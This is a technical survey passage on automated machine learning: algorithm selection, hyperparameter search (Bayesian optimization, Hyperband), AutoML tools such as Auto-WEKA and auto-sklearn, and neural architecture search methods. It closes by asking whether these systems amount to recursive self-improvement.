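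Meta-gradients are only one way to search for such rules. Others include evolving a network that acts as the rule and asking a language model to propose the rule as code. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers had hardly ever compared these methods. Their own comparison covered performance, the number of samples needed, training time and how easily people can understand the result. Code has an advantage in understandability because a person can read a short program far more easily than the weights of a meta-network.

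DeepMind has since also searched for learning algorithms written as code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how the company used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that has language models write variants of a program and keeps the ones that score best, to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. A standard approach to these games is regret minimization, in which a player tracks how much better each alternative move would have done (its regret) and shifts toward moves with higher regret. AlphaEvolve found rules that beat the best existing ones. One of them, VAD-CFR, reduces the weight of past regrets by an amount that depends on how volatile they have been.

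## AutoML: choosing a learning pipeline and its settings by search

The learning rules in the last section all start from a learner that somebody has already picked. Anyone with a new dataset has to make that choice first, and dozens of algorithms may be suitable. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave the choice a general form. (The report became a book chapter in 1976, the year people usually cite.) Rice's model has a problem x, a description f(x) of its features, a set of algorithms, and a measure p of how well an algorithm does on a problem. The aim is to find a selector S that makes

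p(S(f(x)), x)

as high as possible over the problems people need to solve. For sorting, f(x) might be the length of a list and how far out of order it is. A good selector would choose insertion sort for a short or nearly sorted list, and quicksort for a long, jumbled one.

In *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*, Smith-Miles (2008) recounts that machine learning researchers recognized algorithm selection as a learning task in the early 1990s. Each past dataset, labeled with the algorithm that did best on it, can serve as a training example for the selector. The researchers' work grew into an early form of meta-learning.

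In practice most people went on tuning by hand. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014; first published in 2009) describes the usual procedure. A developer starts with some settings, changes one at a time, keeps each change that helps, and stops when no single change helps. This is a manual local search, and it can get stuck. For example, if a model would do better with a higher learning rate and a larger batch together, but worse with either one alone, the developer will never find that combination.

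Their program, ParamILS, follows the same steps, but when no single change helps, it changes several settings at random, improves the settings one at a time again, and then keeps or rejects the new settings. In one test, ParamILS tuned SPEAR, a program that solves logic problems and has 26 parameters. SPEAR's developer had already spent a week tuning it by hand. With the settings ParamILS found, SPEAR ran more than 500 times faster on a set of software verification problems.

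ParamILS tuned algorithms for hard search problems, not learning algorithms. But three of the four people who wrote the ParamILS article (Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown) then wrote, with Chris Thornton, the paper on Auto-WEKA, an early AutoML system, so at least part of this work carried over directly into AutoML.

### Algorithm and settings as one choice

Researchers had mostly studied the choice of algorithm and the choice of hyperparameters separately. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, combined them into what they called the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, or CASH:

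(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over A ∈ 𝒜 and λ ∈ Λ(A) of (1/k) · [L(A, λ, D₁, V₁) + … + L(A, λ, Dₖ, Vₖ)]

- 𝒜 is the set of available learning algorithms, and A is one of them.
- Λ(A) is the set of all allowed hyperparameter settings for A, and λ is one such setting.
- V₁ to Vₖ are k equal parts of the training data. Each Dᵢ is all of that data except Vᵢ.
- L(A, λ, Dᵢ, Vᵢ) is the loss, here the share of wrong answers on Vᵢ after algorithm A has trained on Dᵢ with settings λ.
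- "argmin" means the choice that makes the rest of the formula as small as possible, and A\* and λ\* are that choice.

If k is 3 and a candidate gets 12%, 15% and 9% of the answers wrong on the three parts, its score is the average, 12%. This scoring method is called cross-validation.

Thornton and colleagues then reduced the two choices to one by treating the algorithm as another hyperparameter. The other hyperparameters depend on it; for example, "number of trees" exists only if the algorithm is a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote). Any search method that can handle such dependencies can solve the whole problem. Unlike Rice's model, CASH has no features f(x), because the search starts afresh on each dataset.

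The lowest error estimate in such a search is usually below the selected pipeline's true error rate. Suppose 100 pipelines all have a true error rate of 20%, and cross-validation misjudges each of them independently, typically by one percentage point. The lowest of the 100 estimates will then be about 17.5%. Researchers therefore have to test the selected pipeline on data that the search never used.

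### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. With five values for each of six hyperparameters, it must try 15,625 combinations. Random search draws each value at random from its range and stops when time runs out.

James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued for random search in a 2012 article. They observed that usually only a few hyperparameters matter much for a given dataset, and that these differ between datasets. A three-by-three grid over the learning rate and one other hyperparameter takes nine runs but tests only three learning rates. Nine random draws would test nine, which is more informative if only the learning rate matters.

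Each random draw has a 5% chance of being among the best 5% of candidates, so 60 draws have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many hyperparameters there are. In a very large space, though, the best 5% may include many mediocre candidates.

### Bayesian optimization

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimization, the method behind the cookie recipes, uses its earlier results. It fits a statistical model to them, which researchers call a surrogate because it stands in for actual training, which takes far longer to run.

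As with the cookies, the search often picks the settings with the largest expected improvement. Let c be the lowest error so far. For each candidate, the surrogate gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ, which together describe a bell curve of possible errors. The improvement is the amount by which the new error falls below c, or zero if it doesn't. Its average over the bell curve is

EI = σ · [u · Φ(u) + φ(u)], with u = (c − μ)/σ

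where φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u and Φ(u) is the area under it to the left of u. EI rises when the predicted error is lower, and also when the prediction is less certain.

As an example, someone is tuning the learning rate of a network and has three results: an error of 24% at 0.00001, 12% at 0.001 and 18% at 0.1. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model which assumes that similar settings give similar errors and which is less certain the further a setting is from those already tried. This one starts from a guess of 18%, give or take 5 points, and treats learning rates within about a factor of ten of each other as similar. After fitting the three results, it gives these values for four candidates:

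| Learning rate | Predicted error μ (%) | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 17.94 | 2.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.002 | 11.96 | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| 0.003 | 12.31 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 14.37 | 2.95 | 0.35 |

For 0.003, u is (12 − 12.31)/2.00 ≈ −0.16, so EI is 2.00 × (−0.16 × 0.44 + 0.394) ≈ 0.65. The search tries 0.003 next. The surrogate predicts a slightly higher error there than the 12% already achieved, but the prediction is uncertain enough to make the run worthwhile. If the run gives an error of 10%, c falls to 10 and the next round starts with four results.

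Gaussian processes work best with a few numerical hyperparameters. They are less suited to CASH because it is hard to define how similar a random forest is to a support vector machine. Auto-WEKA came in two versions, each with a search method that can handle choices between algorithms.

The first method, SMAC, uses a random forest as its surrogate. It takes the average of the trees' predictions as μ and their spread as σ. It picks every second candidate at random, in case the surrogate is misleading. It also scores candidates on one part of the data at a time, so it can drop a bad one after a single training run instead of ten.

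The second method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), compares where good and bad results lie in the search space instead of predicting errors. It splits past results into a good group, by default the best 15%, and a bad group with the rest, then estimates how densely each group covers each region. If ℓ(λ) is the density of good results around settings λ and g(λ) is that of bad ones, expected improvement is highest where g(λ)/ℓ(λ) is lowest. TPE therefore draws many candidates at random and picks the one with the lowest ratio. Because it treats many hyperparameters as independent, it can miss combinations that work only together. Developers later reused TPE to choose prompts for language models.

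### Auto-WEKA: a search over a whole library

Auto-WEKA searched WEKA, a free library of learning algorithms. Its search space had 39 classifiers, several ways to select features of the data, and 786 hyperparameters. Even if each hyperparameter had at most ten values, there would be more than 10⁴⁷ combinations.

In 2012 Thornton and colleagues compared Auto-WEKA with two simpler methods on 21 datasets. One ran all 39 classifiers with default settings and kept the one that did best in cross-validation. The other searched a grid of settings at random and used an average of 400 processor hours per dataset. Auto-WEKA used 120 hours per dataset, in four parallel searches of 30 hours each.

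With SMAC, Auto-WEKA reached a lower cross-validation error than random search on 20 of the 21 datasets. On test data not used in the search, it beat both simpler methods on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. It did best on the largest datasets, where overfitting is less of a danger. On a small dataset about credit applicants, it cut the cross-validation error from 22.5% to 19.6%, but its test error was 28.3%, compared with 27.3% for random search. The improvement in cross-validation did not carry over to the test data, though Auto-WEKA may not have been worse than random search, since the difference was only three of the 300 test cases.

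Random search had the larger budget, but it covered only the 27 basic classifiers and the defaults, whereas Auto-WEKA could also tune combinations of classifiers and select features. The experiment is good evidence for the whole system, but it can't separate the effect of Bayesian optimization from that of the larger search space.

### Auto-sklearn: warm starts and ensembles

Auto-WEKA starts every search from scratch, while a human expert remembers what worked on similar data. *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer, Klein and colleagues, 2015) presented auto-sklearn, which also reuses what worked on similar datasets. It uses SMAC to search a smaller space than Auto-WEKA's, with 15 classifiers from scikit-learn and 110 hyperparameters.

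Auto-sklearn returned to Rice's idea of using features of the data. Its developers first ran SMAC for 24 hours on each of 140 datasets. For each dataset, they stored the best pipeline and 38 features, such as the number of examples and the number of classes. Given a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes the same features, finds the 25 most similar of the 140 datasets and tries their pipelines first. Bayesian optimization then continues from those results, an approach called a warm start.

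Auto-sklearn also keeps good models that a search would normally discard and combines them into an ensemble by averaging their predictions. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the ensemble's accuracy on validation data, until there are 50 members. The same model can be added several times, which gives it more weight.

Even without these two additions, auto-sklearn did significantly better than Auto-WEKA on six of the 21 datasets from the earlier test and significantly worse on three, with no significant difference on the other 12. To test the additions, Feurer and colleagues ran versions with and without each one for an hour on all 140 datasets, always leaving the dataset under test out of the store. Warm starts gave a large advantage from the first pipeline, but the advantage shrank as versions without them found good pipelines too. Ensembles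 improved the results both with and without warm starts. The team compared the versions by average rank, which reflects how often each version beat the others but not by how much.

People prepared auto-sklearn's store before anyone used the tool, and the design has no step that adds a user's dataset to it. The tool therefore stays the same however many people use it. By the definition used here, auto-sklearn learned from earlier tasks but doesn't keep improving itself.

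### TPOT: pipelines of any shape

Auto-sklearn builds pipelines with a fixed structure, consisting of some data cleaning, at most one step that transforms the features, and one classifier. Olson, Urbanowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Tree-based Pipeline Optimization Tool for Automating Data Science*, let the search change the structure too. Their tool, TPOT, represents a pipeline as a tree. Copies of the data enter at the leaves, pass through steps that change them, and merge on the way to a final classifier. One step might compress the features in one copy while another multiplies features together in a second copy.

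TPOT evolves these trees by genetic programming, the technique that Schmidhuber applied to itself in 1987. It starts with 100 random pipelines, scores them, and keeps the best 10% unchanged for the next generation. It fills the rest of that generation by repeatedly drawing three pipelines and picking the best, then alters most of the picks by changing, inserting or removing a step. After 100 generations it has tried about 10,000 pipelines.

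Olson and colleagues compared TPOT with a random forest of 500 trees and with the same number of randomly generated pipelines, using nine standard benchmark problems and 360 simulated genetic datasets. In the simulated data, disease depended on pairs of genetic variants, neither of which had any effect alone. Even on the easiest simulated datasets, the random forest averaged only 63% accuracy, while TPOT exceeded 80%. On most of the nine benchmarks, however, TPOT did no better than the random forest.

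Random pipelines were generally as accurate as evolved ones, so evolution added little accuracy beyond what the search space already offered. But evolution was faster and produced simpler pipelines. On the larger benchmarks, every evolutionary run took less than 48 hours, while none of the random searches finished within 120. Random pipelines averaged six steps and evolved ones four. A version that also rewarded simplicity needed only two.

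The comparison with the random forest may be too favorable to TPOT. Olson and colleagues describe training pipelines on 75% of the data and scoring them on the other 25%, and they also report final accuracy on a held-out 25%. If this was the same 25%, the test data had already been used to choose the winning pipeline. The comparison with random pipelines would be less affected, since that search also kept its best candidate. The group had already warned in the first paper on TPOT, *Automating biomedical data science through tree-based pipeline optimization* (2016), that the tool tends to produce pipelines that overfit.

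### Successive halving and Hyperband

Such searches spend much of their time training candidates that turn out to be bad. Successive halving reduces this time by training many candidates briefly, keeping the best fraction, training those for longer, and repeating. The method comes from research on multi-armed bandits, where a gambler has to find the best slot machine in a limited number of pulls.

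Despite its name, successive halving often keeps a third of the settings after each round instead of half. Suppose it starts with 27 settings and trains each for one epoch (one pass through the data). It keeps the best nine and trains them for three epochs, then the best three for nine epochs, and finally the best one for 27. Each of the four rounds takes 27 epochs in total, so the whole search takes 108. Training all 27 settings for 27 epochs each would have taken 729.

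The danger is that early results mislead. A low learning rate often looks bad after one epoch and good after 27, so successive halving may drop the setting that would have won. Starting with fewer settings and training each for longer reduces this risk, but then the search tries fewer settings. Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues developed, avoids having to choose by running successive halving several times with different starting points. With the same maximum of 27 epochs, it runs four such "brackets":

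| Bracket | Settings × epochs in each round | Total epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 × 1, then 9 × 3, 3 × 9, 1 × 27 | 108 |
| 2 | 12 × 3, then 4 × 9, 1 × 27 | 99 |
| 3 | 6 × 9, then 2 × 27 | 108 |
| 4 | 4 × 27 | 108 |

Hyperband tries 49 settings in 423 epochs, compared with 1,323 if it trained them all in full. It needs fewer than 423 if the program can save a partly trained model and resume from there. The fourth bracket trains every setting in full, so it doesn't drop settings that improve slowly at first.

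Both methods draw candidates at random, but a surrogate can choose them instead. BOHB (2018) does this by combining Hyperband with Bayesian optimization. *Hyper-Tune* (2022) describes a system that fits a separate surrogate to the results at each training length and combines their predictions.

Successive halving, which stops weak pipelines early, doesn't always improve results. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues used it in PoSH Auto-sklearn, the system with which they won an international AutoML competition. In *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020), they tested the system on 39 datasets, scoring results from 0, roughly the best for a dataset, to 100, the worst. With ten minutes per dataset, the system averaged 4.11 with successive halving and 3.70 without it. With an hour, the averages were 3.19 and 3.08. The team called the comparison inconclusive. They expected the method to help most on large datasets,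 where there isn't time to train many pipelines in full.

### AutoML tools that tuned themselves

All these tuners have settings of their own. TPE needs a boundary between good and bad results, and Hyperband needs a value for the fraction it keeps. In the learning-rate example, the Gaussian process treated rates within about a factor of ten as similar. With a factor of a hundred, 0.002 would have had a higher expected improvement than 0.003 (0.35 compared with 0.33). Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, call such settings "notoriously hard" to get right and find it somewhat ironic that a method for choosing settings has this problem.

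One solution is to tune the tuner's own settings. *Towards Assessing the Impact of Bayesian Optimization's Own Hyperparameters* (2019) describes experiments in which a second optimizer did this for Bayesian optimization. This takes a lot of computation, because scoring one version of the tuner requires a complete tuning run. If a run trains 100 models, then trying 50 versions of the tuner on five datasets takes 25,000 training runs. The second optimizer also has settings, so someone still has to choose them. Thornton and colleagues left the settings of SMAC and TPE at their defaults. They expected only small gains from tuning them, and warned that doing so would require separate datasets to guard against overfitting.

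Hutter and colleagues applied ParamILS to itself. It had four main settings, including how many parameters to change at random when it got stuck. The developers had spent roughly a week of work setting these by hand. One copy of ParamILS searched for better settings for a second copy, judging each candidate by how well the second copy tuned other programs in an hour. The experiment took about 500 days of processor time, spread over many machines, and tried 81 of 240 possible combinations. The new settings gave slightly better average results on four of five tuning problems and slightly worse ones on the fifth, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

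Although ParamILS was tuning itself, this was not recursive self-improvement. By Luo and colleagues' test, the experiment did not establish that ParamILS had become a better improver. The outer copy kept its default settings throughout, to prevent changes in the inner copy from affecting it, so no gain could have carried over into a next round. The two copies also ran different variants of the search, because one was easier to run in parallel. A second round would have put the tuned settings into the outer copy and checked whether it then found better settings than the default version could in the same processor time.

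Auto-sklearn 2.0 is a harder case because it did get better. Its predecessor, PoSH Auto-sklearn, replaced the store of similar datasets with a fixed list of 32 complementary pipelines. A program builds this list one pipeline at a time, adding whichever most reduces the average error given those already on it. But users still had to make choices such as whether to use successive halving and how many parts to split the data into for validation. Feurer and colleagues defined eight combinations of these choices, called policies. They ran the tool with each policy on 208 datasets and trained a selector to predict which would work best on a new dataset. The selector needed only the number of examples and the number of columns. Bayesian optimization tuned the selector's own settings.

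The table gives the results on the 39 test datasets, using the same scale as before.

| Version | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-sklearn 1.0 | 16.21 | 7.17 |
| PoSH Auto-sklearn | 4.11 | 3.19 |
| Auto-sklearn 2.0, one policy for all datasets | 3.69 | 2.44 |
| Auto-sklearn 2.0, a policy for each dataset | 3.58 | 2.47 |

The biggest drop, from 1.0 to PoSH, came from changes that people designed, and much of it occurred on a few large datasets where the old version ran out of time or memory. The smaller drop after that came from choosing the policy automatically. Nearly all of that smaller drop remained when the tool used the single policy that did best on average across the 208 datasets, so choosing a policy for each dataset added little.

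Still, Auto-sklearn 2.0 outperformed its predecessor on datasets not used to build it, which is the first requirement of the test for recursion. The older tool also contributed to its successor, since the candidates for the list of pipelines came from running Auto-sklearn on the 208 datasets. But the published experiments stop after this one round. To test for recursion, the team would have had to build two successors with the same budget, one from pipelines found by version 2.0 and one from pipelines found by version 1.0, and compare them.

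Further rounds of the same procedure would also probably have brought little improvement, because people had written the eight policies and the procedure for training the selector, and the system could change neither. Feurer and colleagues calculated that always picking the best of the eight policies would have given scores of 2.33 and 1.22. No selector could have done better unless someone had added better policies.

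## Neural architecture search: reinforcement learning used to design networks

The searches in the last section chose among existing learning algorithms. Designing a neural network involves many more choices, including how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. A tuner that expects a fixed list of settings handles this poorly, because a network with 30 layers has more settings than one with 10, and its connections form a graph. Researchers have tried to automate network design since at least the late 1980s, according to the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, but few people paid attention until two Google researchers turned the task into a reinforcement learning problem.

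In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. They took their goal from AutoML and their search method from reinforcement learning.

### How the controller worked

The controller is a small recurrent network that generates a description of another network one choice at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word. For images, it designed convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the image to detect patterns.

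1. *Describe.* For each layer, the controller picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It assigns a probability to every option, draws one, and uses that choice as input for the next. It also decides which earlier layers should connect directly to the new one.
2. *Train.* The program builds this network and trains it from scratch for 50 epochs on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.
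3. *Score.* The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward is the best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed.
4. *Update.* REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts the controller's weights so that designs with high rewards become more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes neural architecture search as a reinforcement learning problem in which each design choice is an action, the unfinished description of the network is the state, and the reward comes only at the end.

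Ordinary gradient training would not work here, because accuracy has no derivative with respect to a choice such as "3 pixels or 5". REINFORCE needs only the derivative of the controller's own probabilities. It moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) · Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in the description of network k, and Rₖ is that network's reward. The gradient ∇ log P is the direction that makes the choice more likely. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier results, and subtracting it reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

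Suppose b is 0.75 and two networks reach accuracies of 95% and 90%. Their rewards are 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 and 0.90³ = 0.729, so the factors Rₖ − b are about +0.107 and −0.021. The update makes every choice in the better network more likely and every choice in the other slightly less likely. Because all choices in a network get the same factor, a poor filter size in a good network is reinforced along with the good choices around it. Such errors average out only over many networks.

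### What the search cost and found

Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight networks at a time, so the search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. It trained 12,800 networks in total. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) puts the duration at 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives 21 to 28 days.

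The best network misclassified 3.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet, a similar human design. But people contributed to that result at several points. The controller's first successful design, with 15 layers, had an error of 5.50%. When the controller could also choose how far the filters moved at each step, the search space grew and the error was 6.01%. Zoph and Le then allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at fixed positions and had the controller design blocks of three layers instead of single ones. That lowered the error to 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered it to 3.65%. Another version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%, using a kind of layer that Zoph and Le had left out, so the search had come close to the best human designs but had not clearly beaten them.

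In a separate search, Zoph and Le looked for a new recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every step, for predicting words in Penn Treebank text. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. After the same number of trials, the controller's best cells were clearly better than those found by random search.

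### Smaller search spaces and evolution

Human designers often build a network by repeating one good module. Zoph and colleagues therefore had the controller design only two small modules, called cells, and people decided how to stack them. One cell keeps the image size and the other halves it. The search took 2,000 GPU-days (500 GPUs for four days), though on faster processors than the earlier search. Cells found on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They reached 82.7% accuracy there, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design.

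In this space, random search did only slightly worse than the controller. Zoph and colleagues had built the space from operations already common in published networks, so even a random combination was often good.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) searched the same space without a controller. The method starts by training a population of 100 random networks. It then draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, and makes one random change to the copy, such as swapping an operation or rewiring a connection. It trains the changed copy, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest network.

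Evolutionary methods usually remove the worst member instead. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes gets a high score by luck. If only the worst networks are removed, a lucky one can stay for the whole search and produce many descendants. If the oldest are removed, a design can survive only through copies that the program retrains from scratch, so it has to do well repeatedly. Real and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores, and removing the oldest worked better there.

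They also compared evolution, the controller and random search, giving each method five runs of 20,000 networks with the same training code and hardware. Before that, they had tried five configurations of evolution and eight learning rates for the controller. Evolution improved faster at first and finished at about the same accuracy as the controller, with networks that needed less computation to run. Both beat random search. This is good evidence that a learned controller wasn't necessary, at least in this search space. The full-scale comparison covered only one search space and one dataset, although smaller tests on others gave similar results.

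Evolution made the search simpler but not cheaper. A run still occupied 450 GPUs for about a week.

### ENAS: one set of weights for all candidates

All these searches trained each candidate from scratch, recorded its accuracy and discarded its weights. Pham and colleagues developed a method called ENAS that reuses weights instead. It combines every operation and connection a candidate might use into one large graph, and each candidate is a part of that graph. Candidates that include the same operation share its weights.

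The search alternates between two steps. The program first holds the controller fixed and trains the shared weights on networks that the controller samples. It then holds the weights fixed and trains the controller with REINFORCE, using accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. Scoring a candidate this way takes a moment instead of hours. At the end, the program samples several designs, picks the best and trains it from scratch.

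ENAS found its cells in 11.5 hours on a single GPU. They had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for the earlier cells that took about 2,000 GPU-days to find. Both results used cutout, a training technique that blanks out part of each image.

Sharing weights makes the scores of candidate designs less accurate, because two candidates may need different weights in the same operation. A design that scores well with shared weights may therefore not be the best when trained alone. To check that the search mattered, Pham and colleagues trained a randomly drawn pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for the ENAS cells (both without cutout). But this compared a single random pair with the best of several ENAS designs. A random search that also kept its best candidate would have been a harder test.

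### DARTS: choosing connections by gradient

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Their method begins with all the possible operations on every connection at once, and mixes their outputs:

mixed output = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

Each operation has an adjustable number α, and a higher α gives it a larger share. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The shares vary smoothly with α, so accuracy now has a usable gradient with respect to the design.

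DARTS seeks the α that minimizes

L_val(w\*(α), α), where w\*(α) minimizes L_train(w, α)

L_train and L_val are the losses on training and validation data. The inner loop trains the weights w and the outer loop adjusts α, so *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) presents DARTS as a two-level optimization problem. Computing w\* exactly would require a full training run for each change in α. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the result of a single training step, w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), where ξ is the step size. Meta-gradients use the same shortcut. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and connections, drops the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch.

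Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with cells from earlier searches, using cutout throughout. They retrained the two cells that had taken a lot of compute to find, using their own code, and chose the best of several cells for each method that needed less compute.

| Search method | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller, separately trained networks | 2,000 | 2.83% |
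| Regularized evolution | 3,150 | 3.12% |
| ENAS | 4 | 2.91% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search, best of 24 cells | 4 | 3.29% |

DARTS was not the most accurate method, since another cell from regularized evolution had reached 2.55% error with its own team's training code, but it came close with about a thousandth of the computation. The table also shows that there was little to gain, as DARTS and random search differed by only about half a percentage point.

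A further experiment showed that the outer loop needs separate data. When Liu and colleagues tuned α and the weights on the same combined data, the error rose to 4.16% or 3.56%, depending on the procedure, and both results were worse than random search. The design had probably overfitted the examples used to train the weights.

DARTS's final selection step is a weak point because it returns a different network from the one DARTS optimized. In the example above, it would keep the operation with a 67% share and delete two others that together supplied a third of the mixture. DARTS can also collapse, filling a cell with connections that only pass their input along. Even so, researchers later reused both shared weights and learned connections when designing agents.

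### AutoML-Zero: evolving the whole learning algorithm

Every search so far combined human-designed parts and trained the result with a human-designed gradient method. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) set out to search for complete learning algorithms with as few human-designed parts as possible.

"AutoML-Zero" represents an algorithm as a short program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list excludes derivatives and machine learning concepts. To score a program, the system runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs only Predict on validation examples.

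The search uses regularized evolution, which starts from empty programs and inserts, removes or changes instructions at random. Each processor core can test thousands of programs per second, partly because the tasks are tiny and the system skips programs that behave identically to ones it has already scored.

Good programs are very rare in this search space. Even when the task was to fit a linear relationship with a restricted set of instructions, only about one random program in 10⁷ did as well as the standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that easy task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. Real and colleagues contrast this with architecture search, where people had filled the search spaces with good solutions and random search did nearly as well as more advanced methods in 2019 comparisons.

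In one experiment, each task was to reproduce the outputs of a hidden two-layer neural network. With only one task, evolution wrote that network's weights directly into the program. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, memorizing no longer worked, and evolution produced a Learn function that computes the error, passes it back through the second layer and corrects both layers. This is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Real and colleagues had made it easier to find by limiting the instructions in this experiment to those such a network needs and fixing the length of each function.

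They lifted these limits for a harder test, which was to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best one reached 84.1% accuracy on test data, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network that had received the same total amount of computation for tuning. It had rediscovered several known techniques:

- adding noise to the input;
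- multiplying inputs together, not just adding them up;
- scaling each gradient to a fixed length;
- combining the weights from all training steps for the final predictions.

Evolution also adapted a working algorithm to the training conditions. When training time was limited, a learning rate that falls over time appeared in all 30 runs, compared with three of 30 when there was more time. With only 80 training examples, a form of added noise appeared in eight of 30 runs, compared with none of the 30 control runs with 800 examples. Given the controls, these adaptations are unlikely to be accidents.

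People still chose the three functions, fed in examples one at a time, and had to work out by hand what the evolved code did before they could tune it for new tasks. The system also could not express some important techniques, such as convolution.

### Tuning reinforcement learning agents while they train

Architecture search used reinforcement learning for AutoML, but researchers have also used AutoML to tune reinforcement learning, where good settings are especially hard to find. An agent's data come from its own behavior, so a setting that suits it early in training, when it needs to explore, may be wrong later.

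Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, changed hyperparameters during training. Their method, population-based training, trains many agents side by side, each with its own hyperparameters, and compares their scores from time to time. As *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes, an agent that has fallen behind replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better agent (the "exploit" step), then changes the copied hyperparameters at random (the "explore" step). For example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.001 might take over the weights of one with a rate of 0.0003 and continue training with a rate of 0.00036.

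The method therefore tests each new setting on an agent that already performs well, without restarting training. Over time, the surviving agents go through a schedule of settings, which a search for one fixed value could not find. In tests at DeepMind, reinforcement learning agents trained this way learned faster and performed better by the end of training. The method takes about as long as a single training run, but it needs processors for the whole population.

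The weakness of population based training is that it favors changes that help quickly. Lowering the learning rate often brings a quick gain, so agents with low rates win the early comparisons and the others copy them. Good hand-designed schedules keep the rate high for much of training, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* warns that lowering it too early can leave the population with worse networks. DARTS and meta-gradients may share this problem, since they also evaluate a change by its effect shortly afterward.

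Population-based training is part of automated reinforcement learning (AutoRL). *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into modeling the problem, choosing the algorithm and setting its hyperparameters. AutoML already covered the last two. Modeling the problem means deciding what the agent observes, what it can do and what earns reward. For a warehouse robot, this includes whether it sees the positions of other robots and whether it is rewarded only for completed deliveries or also for progress toward them. Parker-Holder and colleagues add the design of training environments, and mention that AutoRL has already helped with designing RNA molecules.

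A search that can change the reward also needs a fixed measure of success, for the same reason that meta-gradients do.

### Was the controller a self-improving agent?

Zoph and Le wrote that their controller "will learn to improve its search over time", and in a limited sense it did. The controller proposed designs, received a reward for each, and kept what it learned in its weights. The best evidence is the search for recurrent cells, where it outperformed random search. The evidence from the image search is less clear, because its networks also grew deeper on a schedule that people had set. By the definition used here, the controller improved itself as a designer, much as AlphaZero did as a player. It was still only a learning system in the stricter usage of Ren and colleagues, because people had designed REINFORCE, the reward and the controller's architecture, and the controller changed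 none of them.

Even the controller's improvement at designing networks had little chance to last. Zoph and Le reused the networks the search found, but they did not test whether a trained controller would design better networks for a new task. They showed only that its proposals improved within a single search.

The larger difficulty is that the controller designed a system other than itself. An image classifier can't design networks, so a more accurate one helped with the next proposal only through a higher reward for the controller. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the improved network played the next games.

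Zoph and Le could have tried to improve the controller with one of its own designs. The controller was a recurrent network built from standard LSTM cells, and the Penn Treebank search had found a cell that predicted text better than LSTM. They tried the new cell in a translation system, where it brought a small gain, but they report no controller built from it. Such a controller might have found better designs than the original in the same number of trials, which would have made it better at improving networks. To show recursion, this second controller would then have had to design a cell for a third controller that improved on the second, and to do so better than the original controller could have.

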